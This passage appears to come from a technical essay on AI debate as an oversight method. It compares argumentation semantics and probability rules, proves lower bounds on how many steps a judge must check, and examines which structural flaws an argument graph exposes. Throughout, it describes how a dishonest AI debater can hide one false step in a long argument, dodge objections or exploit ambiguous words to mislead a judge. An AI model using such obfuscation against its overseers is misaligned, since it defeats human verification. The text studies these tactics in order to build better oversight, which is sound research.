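The best-known defence of the weakest link rule comes from the philosopher John Pollock. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he considers a case with almost the same numbers as the running example. If 100 independent premises each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that all of them are true is only 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could be justified in drawing a conclusion from all 100. But an engineer designing a bridge will readily compute the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. Pollock infers that a conclusion deduced from justified premises is itself justified, however many premises there are,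 and is as well justified as the weakest of them. To cover defeasible steps, he treats each one as an additional premise of the form "if P, then Q", with the same strength as the step.

However, the bridge is a poor analogy for obfuscated arguments. Each of the engineer's 100 measurements is probably slightly off, but the girder can still be strong enough because small errors change the computed size only slightly and engineers leave a safety margin. In the running example, by contrast, a single false subclaim would remove the support for the conclusion.

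Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* gives a probabilistic reply to Pollock. A conjunction can be no more probable than its least probable part. Pollock treated this upper limit as the exact value, partly because minimums are quick to compute. Verheij instead measures the strength of a reason by the conditional probability of its conclusion given its premises, and accepts that a conjunction may lack support even when each part is well supported. For example, if two witnesses name different culprits, there is some reason to believe each accusation but none to believe both.

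The table shows what each method gives for the main claim in the running example, first with all subclaims at 0.99 and then after the judge refutes one.

| Method | All subclaims at 0.99 | One subclaim refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.99 | 0 |
| Independent product | 0.366 | 0 |
| DF-QuAD, 100 supporters, base score 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Quadratic energy, 100 supporters, base score 0.5 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 |
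| DF-QuAD, 100 doubts as attackers, base score 1 | 0.366 | 0 |
| Quadratic energy, 100 doubts as attackers, base score 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Three of the methods respond correctly once someone finds the false subclaim. Before that, their outputs for the running example range from 0.366 to 0.99, although the correct value is 0.

### Why separate scores are not enough

Suppose the judge's scores are accurate, so that each of the 100 subclaims really does have a 99% chance of being true. This leaves open how the doubts are related to one another:

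- Exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.
- The doubts are independent. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.366.
- The subclaims are all true or all false together, perhaps because they all depend on one instrument that has a 1% chance of being broken. The probability that all 100 are true is 0.99.

A rule that uses only the separate scores receives the same input in all three cases, 100 copies of 0.99, so it must return the same output, s. Its error is s in the first case and the difference between s and 0.99 in the last. These errors add up to at least 0.99, so at least one is 0.495 or more. If the judge accepts claims that score above some threshold, the judge will accept the main claim in all three cases or in none.

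As long as the graph and the scores are the same in each case, this proof applies to every formula in the table and to any future formula, however complicated. The same is true whether the modeller draws supporters, doubts or sets.

The separate scores do limit the probability that all the steps hold. It is at most the lowest score. It is at least 1 minus the sum of the individual doubts (or 0, if the sum is more than 1), because the probability that at least one step is false can't exceed that sum. Every value between these limits is possible. For ten steps at 0.99, the probability lies between 0.90 and 0.99, which is precise enough for many purposes. For 100 such steps, it can be anywhere between 0 and 0.99.

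The weakest link rule always returns the upper limit, so it favors whoever made the argument as much as the scores allow. The lower limit is exactly right when at most one step can be false. For example, a judge who thinks the running example and its honest twin are equally likely should give each subclaim a score of 0.995. The lower limit is then 1 − 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, which is the correct probability that all the subclaims are true. The product gives 0.61 and the weakest link 0.995. But to know that the lower limit is right, the judge has to know that there is at most one flaw, which can't be learned from the scores.

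### Lotteries and prefaces

Philosophers have discussed the same difficulty for decades through two paradoxes. In Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, a fair lottery has a million tickets and one winner. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, so it seems reasonable to believe that each one will lose. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false. In David Makinson's preface paradox, a careful writer believes every claim in her book but admits in the preface that a book of that length probably contains a mistake.

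Pollock (1994) argues in *Justification and Defeat* that the two cases need opposite answers. He thinks nobody is justified in believing that a particular lottery ticket will lose. Someone who believed this would refuse to buy the ticket at any odds, yet it would be sensible to pay a dollar for a one-in-a-million chance of a billion dollars. The arguments that the individual tickets will lose all defeat one another, which Pollock calls collective defeat. He thinks the claims in the book, by contrast, are all justified, and so is their conjunction.

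The two cases differ in how the claims bear on one another. If 999,999 tickets have lost, the remaining one must win. But the truth of all the other claims in a book is no reason to think the remaining one is false, and may even be a reason to trust it.

Both cases arise in debate. The running example is like the lottery, because if 99 of the subclaims are true, the last must be false. An honest argument with independent doubts is like the book. On Pollock's account, the judge should believe none of the subclaims in the running example but should believe the whole honest argument, and both verdicts would be right. But the judge does not know which case it is, because an honest and a dishonest opponent will both say that one of the subclaims is false.

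Pollock's answer to the preface paradox is also hard to accept in full. Pollock supposes that someone makes 10,000 independent colour judgements and that colour vision is at most 99.9% reliable. The probability that all the judgements are correct is about 1 in 22,000. Pollock fears that if this counted against the individual judgements, nearly all everyday beliefs would be unjustified. He therefore treats the conjunction of justified claims as justified too. But a judge could share that fear and still decline to bet that all 10,000 judgements are correct.

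Other philosophers have given up the assumption that people may freely combine their beliefs. Kyburg rejected it outright. Makinson describes conjunction as a "lossy" rule that loses some support with each use, and argues that it is sometimes rational to hold beliefs that can't all be true. A judge who accepts only conclusions with a probability of at least 0.9 can combine ten independent steps scored 0.99 each, but not eleven.

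Prakken's *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference* builds a version of this middle position into ASPIC+. Prakken reasons that a deduction from two or more fallible arguments adds up their fallibility, so it can be weaker than any of them. The revised system therefore lets a debater attack the conclusion of such a deduction directly, which standard ASPIC+ forbids. It also lets an argument built from many premises rank below each premise it attacks.

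In the running example, this removes the 101-way tie between the 100 subclaims and the honest debater's denial. If all these premises have equal rank and every argument that combines 100 of them ranks lower, the combined arguments are too weak to defeat any single premise, while the denial defeats the argument for the main claim. Grounded semantics then accepts all 100 subclaims and the denial, and rejects the main claim. This reasonably describes the honest debater's belief that each step is probably fine and the conclusion is wrong. But the honest twin has the same graph, so under the same ranking the system also rejects the twin's true conclusion.

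### Probabilities for combinations of steps

To tell the cases apart, a method needs information about how the doubts are related. Probabilistic argumentation frameworks can represent this information. As Alfano and colleagues describe them, these frameworks assign probabilities to possible worlds, each a version of the graph with some uncertain arguments present and others absent. An ordinary semantics then computes which arguments to accept in each world. An argument's final score depends on the probabilities of the worlds in which the semantics accepts it.

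In the running example, the argument for the main claim exists only in the world where all 100 subclaims are present. If the modeller treats the subclaims as independent, that world has a probability of 0.366. If the modeller gives a probability of 0.01 to each of the 100 worlds with exactly one subclaim missing, the main claim gets 0. If the modeller gives 0.99 to the world with every subclaim and 0.01 to the world with none, the main claim gets 0.99. The framework returns the correct answer each time because the modeller supplied the information that separate scores leave out.

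One hundred uncertain subclaims give 2^100 possible worlds, or about 10^30, so nobody could list a probability for each world. Computing the scores can also be very hard, at least as hard as counting the solutions to a satisfiability problem. Neither obstacle matters much in this example, because a short description covers all the relevant worlds. It is harder to find someone who can supply the right description. One could make a debater commit to joint probabilities and penalize mistakes. This is the idea behind the estimator in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate rules.

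Some of this information can be expressed without numbers. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2026) studies graphs in which some arguments may or may not be present, with rules about which combinations are possible. One type of rule is that certain arguments cannot all be present together. Applied to the 100 subclaims, this rule expresses exactly what the honest debater knows about them.

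Proietti and Yuste-Ginel show that ASPIC+ with uncertain premises or inference rules requires a different type of rule, under which, if some arguments are present, at least one of certain others must be too. A world where every argument is present always satisfies rules of this type, so marking the 100 premises as uncertain can't by itself rule out that they are all true. The modeller has to add the honest debater's knowledge separately, and the judge then has to decide whether to believe the debater who asserts it.

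### The cost of caution

A judge who cannot get this information could cautiously multiply the scores. The running example then scores 0.366, and the judge rejects it. The honest twin gets the same score if its steps look equally plausible, so the judge also rejects a sound argument.

Under the product rule, a 100-step argument needs an average step score of about 0.993 to reach 0.5, and about 0.999 to reach 0.9. The result is very sensitive to small differences in scoring. If every step scores 0.98, the product is 0.13, and if every step scores 0.999, it is 0.90. Lay judges like those in the physics debates could hardly detect such differences, so their scores could produce almost any result between 0 and 1.

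The product rule also gives debaters a reason to change how finely they divide an argument. A dishonest debater can merge 100 steps into ten. If the judge scores each of the ten at 0.99, the argument now scores 0.90. An opponent of a sound argument can instead demand that every step be divided into smaller ones, each adding a new doubt of 0.01. Neither tactic would work on a judge with perfectly consistent scores, who would score a merged step lower than its parts, but people tend to judge each sentence as it is presented.

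Arguably, a judge should distrust long, fragile arguments anyway. If the doubts are independent and the scores are accurate, about 63 out of every 100 such arguments contain a false step, so rejecting them is usually correct, even though some are sound. Barnes and Christiano likewise concluded that a judge can't trust such arguments when debaters can't locate the flaws.

This is a good reason for the judge not to believe the conclusion, but an honest argument for the right answer to a hard question may well be long, and if the judge rejects every long argument, debate can't help with that question. Training could also push models towards answers with short defences, whether or not they are true, because long, correct arguments would always lose.

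The 0.99 might also reflect the judge's unfamiliarity with the subject more than the quality of the argument. An expert who has carefully checked all 100 steps may be much less likely to be wrong than a layperson can recognize. The product rule then counts the layperson's unfamiliarity 100 times, as if each step carried a separate risk. Such a judge's doubts about the steps are likely to be strongly correlated, since they mostly depend on whether the expert is competent and honest.

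A low score for one answer is not evidence for the other. If both debaters rely on 100-step arguments whose steps all look 99% likely, the product rule gives each argument a score of 0.366. The judge can declare a draw, but if the rules always require a winner, the judge would have to choose one on some other basis.

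## Does seeing the whole graph reduce the number of steps to check?

Neither an attack graph nor a set of separate scores shows where the false step is, so somebody has to check steps to find it. A complete graph might still shorten the search, because it shows how each step bears on the conclusion and therefore which steps are worth checking. Li and colleagues proved how much this can reduce the number of checks. For some arguments the number falls from nearly a million to a few hundred, but for the running example it barely falls.

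Finding a flawed step is harder than checking it. *Debate is efficient with your time* describes a scheme for debaters with unlimited computing power in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation. Bob then points to one step whose result does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads which step Bob chose, the result Alice gave for it, and the two inputs. If the computation has s steps, this takes at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million steps. But the scheme relies on Bob knowing which step is wrong. If he has to guess, the judge will almost always check a sound step.

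### Aggregators and sensitive blocks

An aggregator is a function that computes whether a claim holds, given which of its subclaims hold. If the values of the subclaims are correct, its output must be correct too. The debaters and the judge agree on the aggregator before the debate starts. Li and colleagues' two main examples are a conjunction, where every subclaim must hold, and a majority vote.

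Alice states a truth value for each subclaim. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if flipping her values for all of them, and for no others, would change the aggregator's output. In the running example, the dishonest debater says that all 100 subclaims are true, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. In a vote among 99 papers, suppose Alice says that 66 support the claim. A majority needs 50, so the smallest sensitive blocks each contain 17 of those 66 papers.

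If Alice's main claim is false, the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block, because correcting them changes the output. Bob therefore needs to find a subclaim in this block without knowing which block it is.

Fractional block sensitivity measures how thinly Alice could spread such errors. It is the solution to a linear program, a problem of maximizing or minimizing a sum under linear constraints, and there are two equivalent ways to state it:

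- **Hiding errors.** Give every sensitive block a weight of at least 0, so that for each subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. Make the total weight as large as possible.
- **Searching for errors.** Give every subclaim a weight of at least 0, so that the weights within each sensitive block add up to at least 1. Make the total weight as small as possible.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the hiding problem a packing problem and the searching problem a hitting problem. The two are duals, so their solutions have the same total weight, ρ. Dividing the weights by ρ turns them into probabilities. If Alice picks a block to falsify using the probabilities from the hiding problem, each subclaim is false with probability at most 1/ρ. If Bob picks a subclaim to check using the probabilities from the searching problem, he hits any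 given sensitive block with probability at least 1/ρ. So when both play optimally, one check finds an error with probability exactly 1/ρ.

The value depends both on the aggregator and on what Alice says about the subclaims:

| Rule for the main claim | What Alice says | Smallest sensitive blocks | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 steps must hold | All 100 hold | Any one step | 100 |
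| A majority of 99 papers must support it | 66 support it | Any 17 of the 66 | 66/17, or about 4 |
| A majority of 99 papers must support it | 50 support it | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
| Any one of five arguments is enough | All five hold | All five together | 1 |

For the conjunction, Alice cannot do better than falsifying one step at random, so each step has a 1% chance of being false. For the vote with 66 papers in favour, the value is about 4, which matches Bob's one-in-four chance of catching her in the earlier example. The value falls quickly as the majority grows, from 50 when 50 papers support the claim to 25.5 when 51 do and 5.5 when 60 do.

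When any one of five arguments would be enough to establish the main claim, the claim is false only if all five fail, so Bob can check whichever he likes.

The same aggregator can require many checks in one direction and few in the other. Suppose a debater says that the 100-step argument fails because step 37 is false and the other 99 steps are true. Step 37 is the only sensitive block, so the value is 1 and one check is enough. The honest debater in the running example can't make this claim because they don't know which step to name.

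### Why a conjunction needs so many checks

Li and colleagues' lower bound holds even for a judge who sees the entire tree of subclaims from the start, has an honest Bob as an assistant, and may question Alice for as long as they like. Li and colleagues treat the judge and Bob as a single checker. Each check asks for the human verdict on one leaf of the tree, and the checker can choose it in light of the earlier ones. The bound counts only these checks, not the work of reading the tree or computing a verdict from it.

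Suppose the checker makes at most m checks, and let R be the fractional block sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as one function of its leaves. The proof compares two worlds:

1. In the first world, the main claim is true. For each leaf, note the probability that the checker checks it. These probabilities add up to at most m.
2. Pick a sensitive block at random, using the probabilities from the hiding problem. Each leaf is in the block with a probability of at most 1/R, so the checker makes at most m/R checks inside the block on average. At least one particular block must be no worse than this average.
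3. In the second world, the leaves in that block have the opposite truth values and all other leaves stay the same. The main claim is now false.
4. Run the checker in both worlds with the same random choices and the same strategy for Alice. The two runs are identical until the checker checks a leaf in the block, which happens with a probability of at most m/R. The probability that the checker accepts the main claim therefore differs by at most m/R between the worlds.
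5. A checker that errs with a probability of at most ε in each world accepts the true claim with a probability of at least 1 − ε and the false one with a probability of at most ε. The difference is at least 1 − 2ε, so m must be at least (1 − 2ε) × R.

The last part of the proof shows that R is at least ρ^d if every claim in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ with respect to its own subclaims. Alice can pick a sensitive block among the top-level subclaims, then a sensitive block beneath each subclaim she picked, and so on, with each level making the errors ρ times sparser.

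Grouping the 100 steps in the running example does not lower the bound on the number of checks. Suppose the main claim rests on ten intermediate claims, and each of these rests on ten steps. Every claim is a conjunction of ten, so ρ is 10, d is 2, and R is at least 100. A checker that is right 90% of the time in both worlds has ε = 0.1 and needs at least 0.8 × 100 = 80 checks, the same bound as for an ungrouped list of 100 steps. A simple method needs only slightly more. It checks 90 steps at random and accepts the claim if they all hold, which is always right about the honest argument and right 90% of the time about the flawed one.

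With only 30 checks, no checker can be right more than 65% of the time in both worlds. For the argument with a thousand steps that each expand into a thousand more, a checker would need at least 800,000 checks to be right 90% of the time if all million steps must hold.

The same limit applies to the checker's average performance, not just its worst case, if each of the 100 steps is equally likely to be the false one, because the second part of the proof works by averaging. The checker could do better if flaws tended to occur in a recognizable kind of step.

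Cross-examining Alice doesn't reduce the number of checks either. This agrees with older work on query complexity, which studies how many positions of an input an algorithm has to read. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* mentions a result by Raz and others that questioning an untrusted prover, for any number of rounds, doesn't change the required number of queries. Li and colleagues point out that the growth with ρ^d also follows from Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan's *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), and they add a version for debates with an explicit limit on what m checks can achieve.

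The bound covers Bob's checks as well as the judge's. An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, needs only one human verdict, but the time it takes grows with the number of leaves in the tree, so the debaters still have to do the search.

### Two assumptions behind the bound

The first assumption is that every leaf is a different premise. Real arguments often use a premise more than once, and a graph can show where they do. If the 100 steps rested on only 20 different premises, all of them required, the minimum for 90% accuracy would fall from 80 checks to 16. An obfuscated argument with 100 unrelated steps would still need 80 checks.

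The other assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The checker can learn the verdict on a step only by asking for it, and can't infer it from the verdicts on other steps. An AI debater that could reliably predict human verdicts could search the tree by itself and bring the judge only the false step, but the honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can't find that step even with everything it knows.

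Complexity theory gives some reason to hope that letting the verifier inspect how a computation works would help more. When the verifier has that access, a single untrusted prover can convince it of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that the original debate theorem covers. Li and colleagues doubt that this carries over to people, because someone would more or less have to "read the code" behind human judgement. They leave open whether some milder relaxation would work, or whether a protocol could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

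*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies two such relaxations for a single AI system with no opponent. In the paper, an oracle is any source of answers that a computation consults, such as a person or a database. If the oracle's answers follow a low-degree polynomial, its value at one point is tied to its values elsewhere, and the verifier needs only one query. This guarantee holds against provers with limited computing power. The paper explains that any database can be converted into this form, so the method might suit claims that someone could look up. However, there is no obvious reason why judgements about physics arguments would follow a low-degree polynomial.

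Their other case keeps the black box but requires the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then spot-check a few answers. The running example is not robust in this sense. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for all computations. If the result depends on every answer and the answers are random, the verifier has to check them all.

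### Sampling from a robust argument

For arguments with a low sensitivity, Li and colleagues provide a protocol that comes close to the lower bound. Before the debate, the participants set a limit ρ on the sensitivity they will allow and a number of levels d. At each level:

1. Alice divides the current claim into subclaims and gives a truth value for each. If the aggregator does not produce her stated answer from these values, she loses.
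2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity of her division. If it is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob solves the searching problem, divides the weights by their total, and picks a subclaim at random with the resulting probabilities. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

After d levels, the judge decides whether Alice was right about the last subclaim, and she wins if she was.

If Alice is wrong about the current claim, the subclaims she got wrong form a sensitive block, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. She is wrong about that claim too, so the same reasoning applies at the next level. If her main claim is false, she therefore loses the debate with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever she does. If her main claim is true, and she can find divisions that stay within the limit and answer all the subclaims correctly, she always wins.

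A tree with three levels, in which every claim depends on a vote among 99 subclaims and about two thirds are in favour, has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With a sensitivity of 4, one debate exposes a false main claim with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1/64. Running the debate 147 times raises this probability to 90%. The judge gives one verdict per debate, so the total is 147 verdicts instead of nearly a million. Alice has more work, since she must answer 3 × 99 = 297 subclaims in each debate.

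The saving shrinks when an argument has many levels, even if the argument is robust. At a sensitivity of 4, ten levels give 4^10, or about a million, steps to check. That is still far fewer than the roughly 10^20 leaves in a tree of that depth and width.

Bob never has to decide which subclaims are true. In Li and colleagues' words, he needs "only to understand the structure of the argument" well enough to sample from it. An argument graph records this kind of structure. The 2018 debate theorem, by contrast, requires him to identify a flawed subclaim.

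The protocol does not solve the running example. With a limit of 4, the dishonest debater loses as soon as it presents 100 joint steps, but the honest debater also loses when it presents the honest twin. Raising the limit to 100 allows both arguments, but each debate then has only a 1/100 chance of exposing the flawed one, so a 90% chance of exposing it takes 230 debates. That is more than the 90 checks needed without the protocol, because separate debates can pick the same step twice. The honest debater's best hope is to find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion, and one is enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already included an equivalent condition, which they call stability, in their debate rules.

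Two practical difficulties remain. A claim with 99 subclaims can have up to 2^99 − 1 sensitive blocks, so Bob can't list them all. He can use symmetry for votes and conjunctions, but the calculation might be hard for a less regular aggregator. Agreeing on the aggregator is also difficult, because a dishonest debater would like to present 100 joint requirements as 100 votes, since a unanimous vote has a sensitivity of only 2. The protocol lets the aggregator reject divisions that people can't easily verify, and the debater who proposes one loses, but this only helps if somebody notices that a supposed vote is really a list of requirements.

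### Treating acceptance as an aggregator

The rest of this section extends Li and colleagues' result to argumentation semantics, which they do not discuss. The extension treats the rule that accepts or rejects a node as an aggregator.

Abstract dialectical frameworks make this straightforward. *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (Brewka and Woltran, 2010) introduced them as a generalization of Dung's graphs. Each node has an acceptance condition, which can be any function that determines whether the node is "in" or "out" from the statuses of the nodes that point to it. In Dung's graphs, the condition is always that every attacker is out. Brewka and Woltran wanted to represent legal standards of proof, such as the preponderance of evidence. *Bridging Abstract Dialectical Argumentation and Boolean Gene Regulation* (Azpeitia, Muñoz Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) writes acceptance conditions as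 logical formulas of the type biologists use to model genes switching one another on and off.

An argument with 100 attackers, all supposedly out, has a sensitivity of 100 because any one of them could turn out to be in. If a debater instead claims that the argument fails because one particular attacker is in, the sensitivity is 1.

Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues (2017), in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks. An Overview*, give five possible conditions for a node with two supporters and one attacker. Suppose a debater says that both supporters are in and the attacker is out, so that the node is accepted under all five. The number of checks needed to test this depends on the condition:

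| Condition for accepting the node | Sensitivity | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker out and both supporters in | 3 | Any of the three, with equal probability |
| Attacker out and at least one supporter in | 2 | The attacker half the time, otherwise a supporter |
| More supporters in than attackers | 1.5 | Any of the three, with equal probability |
| Attacker out, or both supporters in | 1 | The attacker |
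| Attacker out, or at least one supporter in | 1 | Any one of the three |

In the fourth row, the node is wrongly accepted only if the attacker is really in and at least one supporter is really out. Checking the attacker will then always reveal an error.

In ASPIC+, an argument with 100 ordinary premises stands only if no attack on any of them succeeds. Joint premises therefore behave like a conjunction, with a sensitivity of 100. If a conclusion has several separate arguments, any one of which is enough, the sensitivity is 1.

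Backup arguments don't make a conjunction easier to check. Suppose each of the 100 subclaims has three independent arguments in its favour. A subclaim fails only if all three are wrong, which should happen less often. But a dishonest debater can still hide the failure in any one of the 100 subclaims, and the sensitivity of the whole graph remains 100. The same is true of a graph in which 100 objections attack the main claim and each have several counterarguments.

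These calculations don't depend on a particular semantics. Given a semantics and a rule for deriving a verdict from it, the verdict on the main claim is a function of which leaves hold, and the lower bound applies to every such function. The proof doesn't count the work of computing the verdict, so a better algorithm for doing that would not reduce the number of checks. Switching semantics can reduce the number only by changing the function.

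For a conjunctive argument, that means computing the wrong function. With 100 separate supporters, for example, DF-QuAD keeps the claim's strength above 0.9 as long as one of them keeps its score. A judge who accepts any claim with a strength above 0.9 is in effect asking whether at least one step holds, although the argument needs all 100. That question has a sensitivity of 1, so one check is enough to test the verdict.

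A graph is more useful when an argument mixes different kinds of support. Suppose a conclusion has three requirements. One rests on ten joint steps, another on a vote of 99 papers with 66 in support, and the third on five independent arguments. All three requirements must hold, so their sensitivities add to 10 + 3.9 + 1, or about 14.9. Under the searching problem, 67% of the checks go to the ten joint steps, 26% to the 66 papers and 7% to the five arguments. The 33 papers that don't support the conclusion get no checks, because an error about them could only strengthen it. If the conclusion is false, each check has at least a 6.7% chance of finding an error. If the only error were one false step among the ten, a checker who ignored the structure and picked at random, with equal probability, from the 81 statements the debater says are true would have a 1.2% chance of finding it with each check.

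## Which flaws does an explicit graph expose?

The 100-step argument is hard to judge because its structure is perfect and its only flaw is in the content of one step. Many bad arguments have structural flaws, which a program can find without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a buyer complains that an online shop took the money and sent nothing, and the shop argues that it owes no refund.

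### Circular support

Suppose a shop says its delivery records are reliable because the shop is honest, and that the shop is honest because its reliable records show no missing parcels. In the graph, each claim has a support arrow to the other, and neither has any other support. A program can find this circle by following the arrows until it returns to where it started.

In ASPIC+, every argument has to start from premises. Neither claim is a premise, so nobody can build an argument for either. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information* (Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2025) gives claims without any argument a separate status, "unsatisfiable".

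In an abstract dialectical framework, each of the two claims is "in" exactly when the other is, so they could both be in or both be out. Grounded semantics leaves them undecided. Stable semantics requires every accepted claim to have grounds that don't lead back to the claim itself, so both must be out. Other systems handle such cycles differently. *Extension-based Semantics of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* (2014) calls support cycles the most controversial issue for graphs with support arrows. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Cyclic Supports in Recursive Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, point out that such graphs can combine several speakers' contributions, so cycles may well arise.

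Gradual semantics can raise the scores of two claims just because they support each other. If both claims have a base score of 0.5, applying DF-QuAD repeatedly raises them to 0.75, then 0.875, and so on toward 1. Quadratic energy raises them to about 0.65. A judge who uses these formulas should therefore check for cycles first.

### Contradictory branches

In one step of its argument, the shop claims that it posted the parcel on Monday. In a distant branch, it claims that it never posted a parcel because the payment had failed. If the argument needs both steps, ASPIC+ will not accept it, even if the buyer never notices the contradiction. Modgil and Prakken prove in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) that an extension containing an argument also contains all its parts. Here two of the parts attack each other, so no extension can contain the whole argument.

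The result is different if the shop offers two separate arguments, as lawyers do when they plead in the alternative. It might say that it owes nothing because it posted the parcel, or else because the buyer never paid. Each preferred extension then accepts one of these arguments, and both lead to the conclusion that the shop owes nothing. Grounded semantics accepts neither argument.

Researchers test argumentation systems against general conditions that rule out such contradictions:

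- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both a claim and its negation.
- Closure: if the system accepts all the premises of a strict rule, it also accepts the rule's conclusion.
- Indirect consistency: nothing that follows by strict rules from the accepted conclusions is contradictory.

Indirect consistency covers contradictions that appear only when three or more claims are combined. For example, the shop might say that the parcel weighed three kilograms, that the van carried it, and that the van's whole load weighed two kilograms. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

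ASPIC+ meets these conditions under grounded and preferred semantics if its strict rules include their transpositions. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (Cramer and Friese, 2026) adds two more conditions, non-interference and crash-resistance, which keep unrelated bodies of information from affecting each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so without this protection a debater could assert and deny that it rained in Paris, then use the pair to attack any claim about the parcel. The paper presents a system that meets all five conditions under a version of preferred semantics.

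In the running example, the consistency conditions reveal no conflict until the honest debater adds the denial of the main claim. From the resulting 101-way tie, the judge learns only that at least one premise is false, which the honest debater had already said. Prakken's revised system avoids the tie but loses closure and indirect consistency.

All these checks depend on someone recording that two claims conflict. Alfano and colleagues use a language model to extract the graph from the text of a debate, and let the user add background rules, such as "no party is both left-wing and right-wing". A program can then report when the extracted information breaks a rule.

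### Unused premises and missing links

Suppose the shop lists 40 facts about its history, staff and awards, and concludes that the parcel arrived. If two of them have a path to the conclusion, a program that follows the arrows backwards from the conclusion will reach only those two, and the judge can ignore the other 38. If none of the facts has a path to the conclusion, ASPIC+ contains no argument for it.

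A debater can get around this by adding a rule that leads from all 40 facts to the conclusion. If the rule is supposed to be strict, a program may be able to test whether it is logically valid. If it is defeasible, somebody has to judge whether the facts support the conclusion.

*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to identify, for each step in a solution to a maths problem, the earlier steps that are necessary and sufficient for it. The model then checks the step against those premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links to find later steps that are logically correct but undermined because they depend on a faulty one. Linking steps to their premises improved the models' ability to identify errors.

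### Unanswered objections

An explicit graph exposes unanswered objections, which a listener can lose track of during a fluent reply. Suppose a buyer objects that a shop's tracking number belongs to someone else's parcel, and the shop replies with a long account of its refund policy. The reply doesn't attack the objection, so both grounded and preferred semantics accept the objection and leave out the shop's argument that it attacks. This would have helped in the 2020 physics debates, where dishonest debaters often dodged questions.

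But an absurd objection also succeeds if nobody answers it. A debater facing 100 frivolous objections has to answer every one, so the rules need some way to make debaters give something up for each objection they raise.

### Flaws that leave no trace

Suppose the shop says that the driver photographed the parcel at the buyer's door, but the photograph shows a different door. The graph looks the same as it would if the claim were true. The Netherlands Police handles complaints of online fraud with a system, described by Odekerken and colleagues, that treats observations as certain premises no argument can attack. If a citizen gives a plausible false answer, the system will validly derive a false conclusion from it.

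A word can also change its meaning between steps. The shop may say the courier delivered the parcel, meaning to a local depot, and then reason that a buyer has whatever the courier has delivered. If the graph uses one symbol for "delivered", the inference looks valid. Separate symbols for delivery to the depot and delivery to the buyer's home would make the missing link obvious, but whoever draws the graph has to notice the ambiguity first. The debater who used "the iceberg" in two senses in the physics debates relied on the same kind of ambiguity.

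A dishonest debater can run the same structural checks before the debate and fix any flaws it finds. Training that penalizes structural flaws also encourages a model to rely on false premises and ambiguous words instead. The checks are still worth running because they are easy to run and eliminate many bad arguments, but they don't help against a carefully constructed obfuscated argument.

### When a verdict can no longer change

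A judge can also use a graph to decide when to stop investigating. In an incomplete argumentation framework, some arguments and attacks are certain and others may or may not be present. Deciding whether each uncertain item is present produces an ordinary graph, called a completion. If an argument has the same status in every completion, the verdict on it is settled. Researchers call this stability, but it is unrelated to the stability condition in debate theory. An uncertain item is relevant if the verdict depends on it under at least one way of deciding all the other items.

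*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* gives an example with three arguments that are definitely present, B, C and E, and two that may be absent, A and D. A attacks B, B attacks C, D attacks C, and D and E attack each other. C may also attack B. Grounded semantics accepts C if and only if D is absent and A is present to defeat B. This is true whether or not C attacks B, so deciding whether to accept C doesn't require investigating that attack.

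Both questions can be hard to answer for large graphs, since u uncertain items can produce up to 2^u completions. Under grounded semantics, deciding whether a verdict is settled is coNP-complete. One completion with a different verdict proves that it is not settled, but nobody knows a short general way to prove that none exists. Deciding whether an item is relevant is NP-complete. One suitable way of resolving the other items proves relevance, but finding it may take a very long time. Under preferred semantics, both problems are harder still if the judge asks whether an argument belongs to every extension.

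Two papers extended this work in 2025. Odekerken and colleagues applied it to ASPIC+, where a new premise can create or defeat many arguments at once. Deciding whether a verdict is settled remains coNP-complete, but deciding relevance becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete, a class believed to be harder than NP. Their algorithms still run fast enough on real police data for live use. If a citizen reports that a parcel never came, the police system asks whether they paid. If they say no, it can rule out fraud and skip its questions about the shop.

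Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, ask instead whether a given set of arguments is an extension. They also introduce strong relevance. An item is strongly relevant if it must be resolved in a particular way to settle the verdict as desired. Both kinds of relevance can be decided in polynomial time for most of the semantics they study, but they found no polynomial-time method for ordinary relevance under grounded semantics.

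### How much can the judge skip?

Suppose a fraud case has 100 uncertain steps. One is whether the buyer paid. The other 99 are split equally among three arguments that the shop deceived the buyer, and each argument succeeds only if all 33 of its steps hold. The buyer was defrauded if they paid and at least one of the three arguments succeeds. An undisputed record already contradicts the third argument, so its 33 steps are irrelevant. The judge first asks about the payment, then works through the other two arguments in order.

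| What the judge finds | Steps checked | Steps skipped |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer did not pay | 1 | 99 |
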